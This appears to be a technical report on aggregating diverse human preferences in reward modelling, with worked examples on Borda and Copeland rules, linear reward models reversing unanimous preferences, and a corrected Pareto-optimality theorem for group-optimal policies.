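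The noise in people's choices carries some information about how strongly they feel, but pooling the choices can hide it. Suppose 60% of annotators pick Y over X 80% of the time, and the other 40% pick X 95% of the time (own example). X then wins 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 50% of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, X's reward exceeds Y's by an average of 0.6 × (−ln 4) + 0.4 × ln 19 ≈ 0.35. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the difference in reward.

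They also bound how much average reward can be lost because of the missing information. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each difference in reward multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent choices. When η is large, the highest possible average reward can be at least about η times the Borda winner's, but never more than a constant times η² times the Borda winner's. No method that sees only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so some of the loss comes from the data and would remain under any other voting rule.

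### Is the pooled optimum Pareto optimal?

If everyone prefers a to b, then a has a higher Borda count than b. Everyone who prefers b to a third answer also prefers a to it, so a does at least as well as b against every other answer, and a also beats b. The same argument works if a is at least as good as b for everyone and better for someone. On a single prompt, therefore, no other single answer dominates the answer with the highest Borda count, as long as the comparisons include every group.

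A mixture of answers can still dominate a policy that maximises the pooled score. In the four-answer example, such a policy always answers B and gives each group 0.4, while a fair coin toss between A and C gives each group 0.5. No mixture can dominate the population-optimal policy.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. If the starting model gives the four answers equal probability, each group's value is 0.40 before training. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy answers B 40% of the time and each group's value rises to 0.42. With β = 0.1, the policy optimises the pooled score harder and answers B 99% of the time, which leaves both groups worse off than with β = 1, at 0.40.

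Alternating between A and C over many similar prompts would match the coin toss, but the pooled model fits each prompt separately and scores B highest every time.

The policy that maximises the pooled reward can be far from the Pareto frontier when prompts cover several subjects, even if each prompt has only two answers. Suppose there are three groups of equal size and three equally common subjects, each important to a different group (own example). On each subject, a detailed answer is worth 10 to the group that cares and nothing to the others, while a brief answer is worth 1 to each of the others and nothing to the group that cares. Two thirds of annotators prefer the brief answer on every subject, so the pooled model always favours it, and each group gets an average of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Always giving the detailed answer would give each group 10/3 = 3.33. Leaving out the Pell Grant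 may therefore be Pareto optimal when that subject is considered alone, but a chatbot that leaves out what each minority needs across several subjects can make every group worse off.

The developer could not detect this problem from the comparisons. If the detailed answer were worth 1.5 instead of 10 to the group that cares, annotators would make the same choices, but always giving it would be worth only 0.5 to each group, and the brief answers would be better for everyone. A rule that favoured detailed answers, or a coin toss between A and C, would fail in other populations with the same comparisons. No method that uses only rankings can distinguish these populations, so Borda count is not especially bad in this respect.

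Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model to these verdicts replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. B still comes first in the four-answer example, because it beats D and ties with A and C, while A and C beat no other answer.

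### Linear reward models can reverse unanimous preferences

A real reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't assign each score independently. The simplest model of this kind is linear. It gives an answer with features x the score θ · x, the sum of each feature times its weight in θ. A developer can build one by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using what remains to compute the features, and fitting only θ to the comparisons.

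Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the unanimity guarantee fails for such models. Their result applies to any loss that depends on the rejected answer's score minus the preferred answer's score, provided the loss can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. With any such loss, the best-fitting linear model on some datasets ranks an answer above one that every annotator prefers. These losses include two common choices, the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss. The failure occurs even when every annotator provides a complete ranking that is itself linear in the features.

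The construction takes three answers, a, b and c, and adds a near copy of each, a′, b′ and c′. In this example, two thirds of annotators rank the answers a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, from best to worst. The other third rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where both prefer c′.

| Answer | Features | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
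| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when θ is about (0.42, 0.09), which wrongly gives c′ a lower score than c. A linear model could have avoided this mistake, since θ = (1, 4) gives scores of 6, 5.9, 5, 4.9, 0 and 0.1 in the order of the table, matching the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues give (1, 1) as the weights for this ranking, but those weights put c above c′. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that the result holds once it is corrected.

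The model would rank c′ above c only if the second weight were more than twice the first. But c and c′ have such similar features that their order barely affects the loss. Getting it wrong adds only 0.02 to the loss on that pair, compared with giving both the same score. Pairs with very different features, such as a and c, affect the loss much more, so they largely determine both weights. Because annotators disagree about those pairs, the best fit keeps their scores fairly close together.

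A policy that maximised this score would answer a, which most annotators like best, so the mistake would do little harm. If every comparison is reversed, the best-fitting weights change sign and c′ gets the highest score, 0.04, although everyone now prefers c to c′. Always answering c then dominates the policy that maximises the score. The pooled optimum of an unrestricted model can't fail in this way, because no single answer is better for everyone than the Borda winner.

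If people's rewards are linear in the features, such a mistake may do little harm. Under the weights (1, 4), c and c′ differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. The harm could be much larger if the features miss something that people care about. For example, two medical answers might differ only in one digit of a dose and have almost identical features.

### Changing the voting rule

Ge and colleagues first considered fitting the linear model to majority verdicts. The fitted model is guaranteed to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever a linear ranking can do so. But no linear method that uses only majority verdicts can always respect unanimous preferences, because the verdict is the same whether 51% or 100% of annotators agree.

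Their solution is a modified Copeland rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that some θ can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. Checking whether a candidate is eligible requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and ranking m answers takes on the order of m² of these programs. In the six-answer example, the rule returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

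The rule can be applied without knowing who belongs to which group, because the pooled comparisons show where annotators are unanimous. But it requires many labels for each pair. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and ten randomly chosen annotators label a pair, there is about a 60% chance that none of them belongs to the group, so a preference that looks unanimous may not be. The rule also relies on every annotator's ranking being linear in the features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule outperforms current training methods.

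### Larger reward models and better-spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making the linear model moderately more complex isn't enough to prevent this failure. They treat the annotators as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which makes unanimity more plausible. Hundreds of people will rarely all agree on which of two answers is better, but one answer can easily be both more helpful and less harmful than another.

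The failure can occur even with a single annotator if the length of θ is limited. For example, an annotator who values two features by the weights (0.1, 1) prefers the answer (−0.01, 0.01) to the very close answer (0, 0). But if the third answer is (1, 0) and θ must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all of the weight on the first feature. This separates (1, 0) from the other two answers but reverses the order of the close pair. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreement makes large score differences fit the comparisons poorly, which limits the length of θ in much the same way.

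Polynomial reward models fail for the same reason. For any fixed degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a set of d(d + 1) + 2 answers on which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference, using only two features and three annotators. That is 4 answers for a linear model and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer can fail, for any fixed width of at least 2 and a suitable bound on parameter size. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of a fixed size fail too when the features are fixed.

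These are worst-case results. In each proof, Hollender and Kraiczy fix the size of the model, then add enough carefully placed answers to make it fail. Their construction uses 27 answers for a network of width 2 and about 1.5 million for one of width 100. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but they don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes on real comparisons.

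Changing the comparisons works better, at least for linear models. A linear model compares two answers by the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best-fitting linear model respects every unanimous preference if these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length. The loss must be convex, bounded below and never decreasing, with a positive slope at zero, and at least two annotators must value the features differently. The guarantee also covers pairs of answers that are not in the data.

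Suppose the best-fitting θ ranked some pair opposite to every annotator's preference. One could then rotate θ towards the difference that everyone prefers, keeping its length fixed, so that its angle to each annotator's own weights shrinks. With evenly spread comparisons, each annotator's part of the loss depends only on this angle and the length of θ, and it falls as the angle shrinks. The rotation would therefore lower the loss for every annotator, so the original θ was not the best fit.

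Both conditions matter, and Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the failure returns when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder because the features of real answers cluster, so the developer may have to reweight the comparisons or collect more. Nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons are enough. The result also covers only linear models with fixed features, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the final layer.

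Even with ideal coverage, the model may go against the majority where opinion is divided. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. A model that always followed the majority would switch from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the first group's share fell below 50%, and a gradual compromise may be better.

### Adding corrections to the scores

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear model but add a separate correction to each answer's score. They minimize the total correction needed to satisfy every unanimous preference, and the majority preferences, by at least a fixed margin. When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can satisfy all of them, so the method drops some of them but never a unanimous one. A single linear program then finds the weights and the corrections. Unlike the modified Copeland rule, this program always has a solution, even if no linear model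 can respect all the unanimous preferences.

However, corrections exist only for the answers in the dataset, so a reward model has to score new answers with the weights alone, and these may still reverse unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program that also penalises the weights for every pair they fail to order by the required margin. This allows larger corrections so that the weights make fewer mistakes on their own.

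The test used data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and their 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a preference.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry model | 2.24% | 22.71% |
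| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| With a penalty on the weights' mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Reversals of unanimous preferences thus occur in real data, though fairly rarely. But Nasipuri and colleagues calculated the percentages on the same comparisons they used for fitting, and weights that fit one set of comparisons well may not do better on new answers. "Unanimous" here means that five people agreed, which is weak evidence that every hidden group would. The language model that produced the features stayed fixed, so the experiment is closer to training only the final layer of a reward model than to training the whole model.

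### Richer features

A model with richer features can give more answers independent scores, which brings it closer to the unrestricted case. To study how this affects the fit, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how far a reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the pooled comparisons. They split this excess exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from answers that the features don't distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the features capture but no single set of scores can reproduce.

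In one example with three answers, two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three equal groups with consistent rankings can produce this cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preferred answer in each pair must score ln 2 higher than the other, but the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no scores fit all three preferences. The best fit scores the answers equally, and its loss per comparison is 0.057 higher than with perfect predictions. If the features can distinguish all three answers, this excess is entirely agreement cost. If they can't distinguish the first answer from the third, equal scores are still the best fit and the excess is the same, but all of it is embedding loss.

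In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, Dong and colleagues found that larger sets of features reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. However, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total if the scores may be any function of the features, because the larger model can ignore the extra features and reproduce the smaller model's scores. A rise in the total must therefore come from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues restrict the scores in their theoretical lower bound, and they also show that training the features and the scores together may not find the best balance.

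Richer features help in practice because they make it easier to correctly order pairs on which all annotators agree. But they can't make one set of scores reproduce a preference cycle, and they add no information about how strongly people feel.

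## The theorem that group-optimal policies are Pareto optimal on the preference labels

A pooled reward model gives each output a single score, so training one means settling every disagreement between annotators. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid this by treating each label as a separate test. Their theorem states that, for noiseless data, every group-optimal policy is Pareto optimal on these tests. This is false as stated, but true if the data contain enough labels and each group's optimal policy ranks outputs as the group does. A developer who found all the Pareto-optimal policies would then have each group's best policy among them, without knowing who belongs to which group. Many other policies are also Pareto optimal under these conditions, including some that serve every group badly.

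### Definitions and proof

The theory covers behaviour that takes several steps, such as a robot's, so each label compares two segments. A segment is a list of states (the situations the system faced) and the action it took in each. A chatbot's answer to a prompt is a segment with one action. The probability a policy assigns to a segment is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the segment's actions.

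A policy passes a label if it gives the preferred segment a higher probability than the rejected one, meaning that the sum of log π(a|s) is higher over the preferred segment. A policy that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% passes "A over B" and fails "B over A". A policy that gives them equal probability fails both.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a policy as Pareto optimal, relative to a set of policies, if there is a label that it alone passes. Members of a hidden group rank all the segments identically, but their reward functions may differ. For example, two people can both rank three answers A, B, C even if one likes B almost as much as A and the other likes B barely more than C. Since the members' optimal policies may also differ, the theorem makes most sense as a claim about each member's own optimal policy.

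Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also call two labels contradictory under a given form of regularisation, such as a penalty on complicated policies, if any policy that passes both has a lower likelihood than a policy that passes only one. Without a penalty, passing more labels always raises the likelihood. If a policy can pass both labels only by incurring a much larger penalty, they think the labels probably came from people with different hidden contexts. For example, one label might favour handing over a cup on the left, and another might favour handing over a nearly identical cup on the right. A robot could pass both, but only by treating the two cups very differently.

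Theorem 1 covers noiseless data and the space of all possible policies. In this setting, any policy that is optimal for a hidden group is Pareto optimal with respect to the labels from all groups.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π is optimal for a group, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues take to mean that π passes every label compatible with the group's values and fails only the incompatible ones. If π were not Pareto optimal, some other policy π′ would do at least as well on every label. They conclude that π′ would then be the group's optimal policy, contradicting the assumption that π is.

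### Dominance instead of unique passes

Under the stated definition, no policy is Pareto optimal among all possible policies. A policy passes a label when one product of probabilities is strictly greater than another, so after a small enough change in its probabilities, it still passes every label it passed before. For example, a policy that answers A 61% of the time passes the same label as one that answers A 60% of the time. Every policy therefore has close neighbours that pass the same labels, so no policy is the only one to pass a label.

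The definition is also too strict for a short list of policies. Suppose three annotators each label one pair of answers to the same prompt, preferring a over b, b over c, and c over a, respectively (own example).

| Answers from most to least probable | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| b, c, a | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| c, a, b | Pass | Fail | Pass |

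Two policies pass each label, so none of the three policies meets the definition. But no policy dominates any of them, because a dominating policy would have to pass all three labels. Then *a* would have to be more probable than *b*, *b* more probable than *c*, and *c* more probable than *a*, which is impossible.

The definition is probably misworded, since the proof uses ordinary dominance and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues elsewhere explain "Pareto-optimal" as "non-dominated". *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023), which shares two authors with their paper, also defines the Pareto set by non-domination, with each training case as an objective. A policy that meets the definition as written is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense, because any policy that dominated it would have to pass the label that only the first policy passes. But the table shows that a policy can be Pareto optimal in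 the ordinary sense without meeting that definition.

### Does a group-optimal policy pass its own group's labels?

The proof also requires a group-optimal policy to pass every label its group makes. This is true for some kinds of optimal policy and some ways of choosing between segments.

The theorem holds for single answers if the policy maximises expected reward plus a constant α times its entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across answers. The best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/α), where r(y) is the answer's reward. Answers with higher rewards are therefore more probable, so the policy passes every label from annotators who always choose the answer with the higher reward.

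For longer segments, the argument needs a result that Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used to train policies directly on comparisons. The optimal advantage A*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s minus the value of following the optimal policy from that state. It measures how good the action was compared with the alternatives. For a policy π* that is optimal with the entropy term,

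A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Suppose annotators prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions have the higher total advantage. By this formula, a segment's total advantage is α times the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. The preferred segment therefore has the higher probability, so the optimal policy passes the label. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues generated the labels in their grid-world experiments from the groups' optimal policies in this way, so the assumption held by construction.

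Hejna and colleagues also multiply later advantages by a discount factor. The definition of passing leaves this factor out, so an optimal policy can fail its own group's label. In the following example, constructed for this report, the annotator gives the second step half the weight of the first, and α is 1.

| Segment | Probability of first action | Probability of second action | Product | Discounted total advantage |
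|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.84 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −2.21 |

The annotator prefers X, but the policy gives Y the higher probability. Using the same discount in the definition of passing would solve the problem, but a developer would have to know how much each annotator discounts later steps.

Annotators who compare total reward instead of regret cause a larger mismatch. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. In one segment, it starts beside the goal, wanders, and then steps onto it. In another, it starts far away and heads straight for the goal, but the segment ends before it arrives. These annotators prefer the wandering segment because it has the higher total reward, but the optimal policy gives the direct one a higher probability and so disagrees with their label. Hejna and colleagues cite evidence that people judge by regret more than by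 total reward.

Even "regret" is ambiguous. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes two quantities that Hejna and colleagues treat as equivalent. The optimal advantage assumes that the system acts optimally after the action in question, while negative regret accounts for how the policy that produced the segment would actually continue. The argument above holds only if annotators judge by the optimal advantage.

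Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues apply their theory to reward functions as well as policies. For reward functions, the assumption is harmless if annotators compare total reward, because a group's own reward function then ranks every pair the same way the group does.

### Starting models and deterministic policies

With the usual KL penalty instead of an entropy term, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so a strong bias in the starting model can outweigh the group's preference. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is ln 3 higher, but the starting model gives the rejected answer ten times the probability. With β = 1, the optimal policy favours the rejected answer by 10 to 3, which contradicts the label, but with β = 0.1 it favours the preferred answer by about 5,900 to 1.

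Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived the equivalent formula for real training data in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured "ranking accuracy", the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Meeting this condition is nearly the same as passing the label. Four preference-tuned models scored 40% to 42% on one dataset. The formula gave median scores of 93% to 99% for perfectly optimised versions of these models.

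Part of the shortfall comes from length, since a longer answer's probability is a product of more terms and so tends to be lower. Correcting for this raised the scores to 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. By the time it predicted new comparisons best, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings. These are small, older models and none is optimal for a hidden group, but the results make it unwise to assume that a trained policy agrees with the labels it learned from.

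A developer could instead count a pass when training raises the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. A group-optimal policy under the penalty always passes this test for single answers, because the factor depends only on reward. But the policy may still give the rejected answer more often, so Chen and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities themselves.

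Without an entropy term or a penalty, an optimal policy can be deterministic, and the theorem then fails even for a complete set of labels. In the earlier four-answer example, the A-first group values A at 1, B at 0.4, D at 0.2 and C at 0. Always answering A is optimal for this group, but it gives B and D the same probability, zero, so it fails the label "B over D", which both groups agree on.

Suppose a policy answers A 97% of the time, B 1.5%, D 1% and C 0.5%. It passes everything that always answering A passes, and also "B over D", so it dominates always answering A on the labels. But its value for the A-first group is lower, at 0.978 instead of 1. A policy can therefore do better on every group's labels without being optimal for any group, contrary to the last step of the proof.

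### Missing labels

Now suppose the group-optimal policy passes all of its group's labels. If π′ dominates it, π′ must pass those labels and a label from another group. This is a contradiction only if the extra label conflicts with the labels that the group-optimal policy passes.

A chatbot gives either a brief or a detailed answer to each of two prompts, one about cooking and one about gardening (own example). To cooks, a detailed cooking answer is worth 10 and a brief one 0, while a brief gardening answer is worth 1 and a detailed one 0. Gardeners assign the same values with the two topics swapped. The developer happens to ask cooks only about the gardening prompt and gardeners only about the cooking prompt, so the data contain two labels, both favoring the brief answer.

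| Cooking answer | Gardening answer | Labels passed | Value to cooks | Value to gardeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief | Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detailed | Brief | Gardening | 5.5 | 0 |
| Brief | Detailed | Cooking | 0 | 5.5 |
| Detailed | Detailed | Neither | 5 | 5 |

The cooks' optimal policy gives a detailed cooking answer and a brief gardening answer. It passes the cooks' only label, but the policy with two brief answers passes both labels and so dominates it. The labels contain no errors, so this is a counterexample to Theorem 1. The policy with two brief answers is also far worse for both groups than the policy that passes neither label.

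Such gaps are normal in preference data. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of datasets either used a single rater or released only combined labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that datasets with several separately recorded labels per comparison were still rare. In PRISM, a large collection of conversations with language models, each conversation has one participant, so no two annotators rate the same item.

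If each prompt has one pair of answers and one label, an unrestricted policy can agree with every label in the dataset. The Pareto-optimal policies are then exactly those that do, so if a group disagrees with even one label, its optimal policy is not Pareto optimal. Keeping only the majority verdict on each pair has the same effect, since the majority's optimal policy agrees with every verdict and the minority's does not.

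Restricting the set of policies can sometimes make the theorem hold where it would otherwise fail. If a developer's model is too simple to pass two labels together, a group-optimal policy that passes one of them may remain Pareto optimal among the policies that the model can represent. This resembles the idea of contradictory labels under regularisation. But the model must also be able to represent the group-optimal policy, and Theorem 1 covers all possible policies.

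### A repaired theorem

Suppose a policy π gives different probabilities to the two segments in every labelled pair. If the data also contains the reverse of every label that π fails, then π is Pareto optimal on the labels.

To prove this, suppose that π′ dominates π. Then π′ passes every label that π passes and at least one that π fails, say "a over b". Since π fails this label and doesn't give a and b the same probability, it gives b the higher probability. The data also contain "b over a", which π passes, so π′ must pass it too. But π′ can't pass both labels, because a and b would each need a higher probability than the other. So no policy dominates π.

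Theorem 1 follows for a group that has no ties and whose optimal policy ranks every labelled pair as the group does. The policy then fails only labels that the group disagrees with. It is Pareto optimal if someone has also recorded the group's view of each pair with such a label. That person can be from outside the group, because the proof uses only the label.

Ties matter because an optimal policy may give equally good segments the same probability. If annotators must always choose, one may record "a over b" for two segments that the group likes equally. The optimal policy fails this label, and a tiny increase in the probability of a may be enough to pass it without failing any other. The new policy would then dominate the old one, even though nobody in the group cares about the difference.

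In the cooking and gardening example, the condition holds once both groups label both prompts. The data then contain four labels, two for brief answers and two for detailed ones. Each policy in the table passes exactly two of them, so no policy dominates either group's optimal policy.

A policy can be Pareto optimal even if it fails a label that has no reversed copy. In the earlier example with the labels a over b, b over c, and c over a, each policy fails such a label but is still Pareto optimal, because the two labels it passes rule out the third. In general, a policy is Pareto optimal on the labels exactly when no other policy passes all the labels it passes and at least one more.

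### How often do both directions appear?

Datasets with several labels per pair contain many reversed labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

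But the condition applies to every label that a group's optimal policy fails, so one missing reversal can break it. If a group makes up 20% of annotators and four randomly chosen annotators label each pair, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Other groups may supply the reversed label on some of these pairs, but not on pairs where only this group holds the reversed preference.

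Whether the labels show a disagreement also depends on which annotators the developer hires. MultiPref has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts for each pair. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. A developer who hired only one kind of annotator would have seen no disagreement on that 9.2%, and a policy that followed the other kind would have failed labels that had no reversed copy.

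### The number of Pareto-optimal policies

Many policies besides the group-optimal ones are Pareto optimal under full coverage, meaning that both directions appear in the labels for every pair on which groups disagree. Any policy that passes every unanimous label and one of the two opposing labels on each disputed pair meets the condition of the repaired theorem, because the reverse of every label it fails is also in the data. The labels it passes on disputed pairs don't all have to come from the same group.

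Suppose two groups disagree about which of two answers is better for each of ten prompts, and the data contain both groups' labels (own example). A policy can favour either answer to each prompt, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination agrees with exactly ten of the twenty labels, so none dominates another. Only two combinations match one group's preferences on all ten prompts. With twenty disputed prompts, there are more than a million combinations, and still only two match one group's preferences on every prompt.

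One of the 1,024 combinations chooses the majority's preferred answer on every prompt. If one group makes up 51% of annotators, this combination is that group's optimal policy. With more groups, the majority can change from prompt to prompt, and the combination may not match any group's optimal policy. The pooled reward model also favours the majority's answer when each prompt has two answers, so a policy trained on it can be Pareto optimal on the labels too. The test is therefore no reason to prefer a policy that serves a minority over one that always ignores it.

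If the groups also agree about five other prompts, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of answers, and still only 1,024 are Pareto optimal. The test rules out the other 97% because each of them goes against the groups' shared preference on at least one of those five prompts.

Large Pareto sets are common when there are many objectives. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes a family of artificial optimisation problems in which fewer than 5% of solutions are Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty. Preference labels are an extreme case because each label is an objective and a dataset may contain tens of thousands of them.

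When a prompt has more than two answers, a policy can reverse a unanimous preference and still be Pareto optimal on the labels. Suppose one group ranks three answers a, b, c, a second group ranks them c, a, b, and both groups label every pair (own example). Both groups prefer a to b. A policy that makes b the most probable answer, then c, then a, passes "b over c" from the first group and "c over a" from the second. Any policy that passes both of these labels must give b a higher probability than a, so it can't also pass "a over b". No policy therefore dominates this one on the labels, although swapping the probabilities of a and b would make both groups better off.

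Hollender and Kraiczy use "Pareto optimality" to mean respecting every unanimous comparison, which restricted reward models can fail to do. The example shows that this requirement differs from Pareto optimality on the labels.

### Labels and group values

The usual definition of dominance for policies, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), compares the value each policy achieves on each objective. If the objectives are group values, one policy can dominate another on those values but not on the labels, or the reverse.

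In the cooking and gardening example, giving two brief answers is Pareto optimal on the full set of four labels but not in group values, because it is worth 0.5 to each group and giving two detailed answers is worth 5 to each. The reverse happens in the four-answer example. Always answering A is Pareto optimal in group values, because no other policy is as good for the A-first group, but another policy dominates it on the labels.

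The difference arises partly because labels don't record how strongly people feel, even when both groups label every pair.

A policy can also pass a label whether it gives the preferred answer often or rarely. It passes "a over b" if it gives a 99% of the time, or if it gives a 51% of the time and b 49%. It still passes if it gives a 1.5% of the time, b 0.5%, and the other 98% of the time gives a third answer that nobody has compared with anything. If the third answer is useless, the policy is nearly useless to every group, whatever labels it passes.

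Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in practice. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often a judge, here another language model, prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. They suggest that pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart eventually damaged the model's general ability to write. Unlike ranking accuracy, win rate depends on the answers a model actually gives, though neither is a group value.

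### Noise within a group

Annotators in the same group sometimes label the same pair differently, and a single annotator sometimes labels it differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from PRISM in which one annotator rated the same response to a question about a celebrity 87 one time and 54 another.

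When a pair has only one label, a mistake in that label can prevent the group-optimal policy from being Pareto optimal on the labels. Suppose a group prefers a to b, but one member mistakenly records "b over a" and nobody else labels the pair. The group's optimal policy disagrees with this label. A policy that follows the label and otherwise matches the optimal policy dominates it on the labels, although following the mistake is worse for the group.

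With more labels per pair, someone is more likely to also record "a over b", and the pair then doesn't prevent the group-optimal policy from being Pareto optimal. The proof of the repaired theorem doesn't require either label to be correct. But when both labels are present, the mistaken one makes a unanimous preference look like a disagreement, so a policy that favours b can also be Pareto optimal.

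This can happen often. If each choice were independently correct with probability 0.8 and there were no ties, people would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the three-day test. Four annotators with identical preferences would then give conflicting labels on 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). This is a rough estimate from a small sample of one kind of comparison, but it exceeds the 39% of pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in MultiPref.

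Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to other causes. They read samples of the diverging pairs and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements were influenced by factors such as response length, response complexity or an unclear prompt. Their analysis explains what annotators could reasonably disagree about, but it can't show that each annotator would make the same choice again, since someone may want a short answer one day and a long one the next.

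Grouping annotators by known categories doesn't remove the noise either. According to Jha, MultiPref assumes that annotators of the same kind don't vary, but the two experts who judged each pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect hidden groups among the experts.

The problem is most extreme under the Bradley-Terry model, where any finite difference in reward leaves some chance that an annotator will choose the lower-reward answer. With enough labels, every pair will therefore be labelled in both directions. Every policy that takes a side on each pair is then Pareto optimal on the labels, including one that always favours the answer everyone likes less. Theorem 1 would hold for the groups' optimal policies, but only because almost every policy would be Pareto optimal.

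If 5% of the labels on a pair go against the rest, they may be mistakes, or they may come from a hidden group that makes up 5% of annotators. If they come from such a group and a developer discards them because few annotators support them, the majority's labels no longer have reversed copies in the data, and the group's optimal policy can stop being Pareto optimal.

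## When hidden groups can be recovered from comparisons

If a developer could work out the hidden groups from the labels, they could much more easily tell whether a rare label is a mistake or a minority's view. Anonymous comparisons of two answers often don't contain enough information to identify the groups. The following example, constructed for this report, has two populations, each with two groups of equal size whose members always choose the answer they rank higher.

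| | B in the middle | A in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the annotators rank | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half rank | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| Every comparison of two answers | 50% each | 50% each |
| Best of all three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A 0%, B 50%, C 50% |

No amount of pairwise data can distinguish these populations, but they need different policies. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their middle choice at 0.6 and their last choice at 0. If B is everyone's middle choice, always answering B dominates a coin toss between A and C, as in the earlier example. If A is everyone's middle choice, the same coin toss gives one group an average of 0.3 and the other 0.8, and it is Pareto optimal.

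Asking annotators for the best of all three answers shows which population they come from. If annotators make no mistakes, these choices and the pairwise comparisons together determine the share of each of the six possible rankings. For example, people who prefer A to B but don't pick A as the best of three must rank C first, then A, then B. Their share is the share who prefer A to B minus the share who pick A from all three, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if everyone ranks B in the middle and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if everyone ranks A there.

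### One response per annotator

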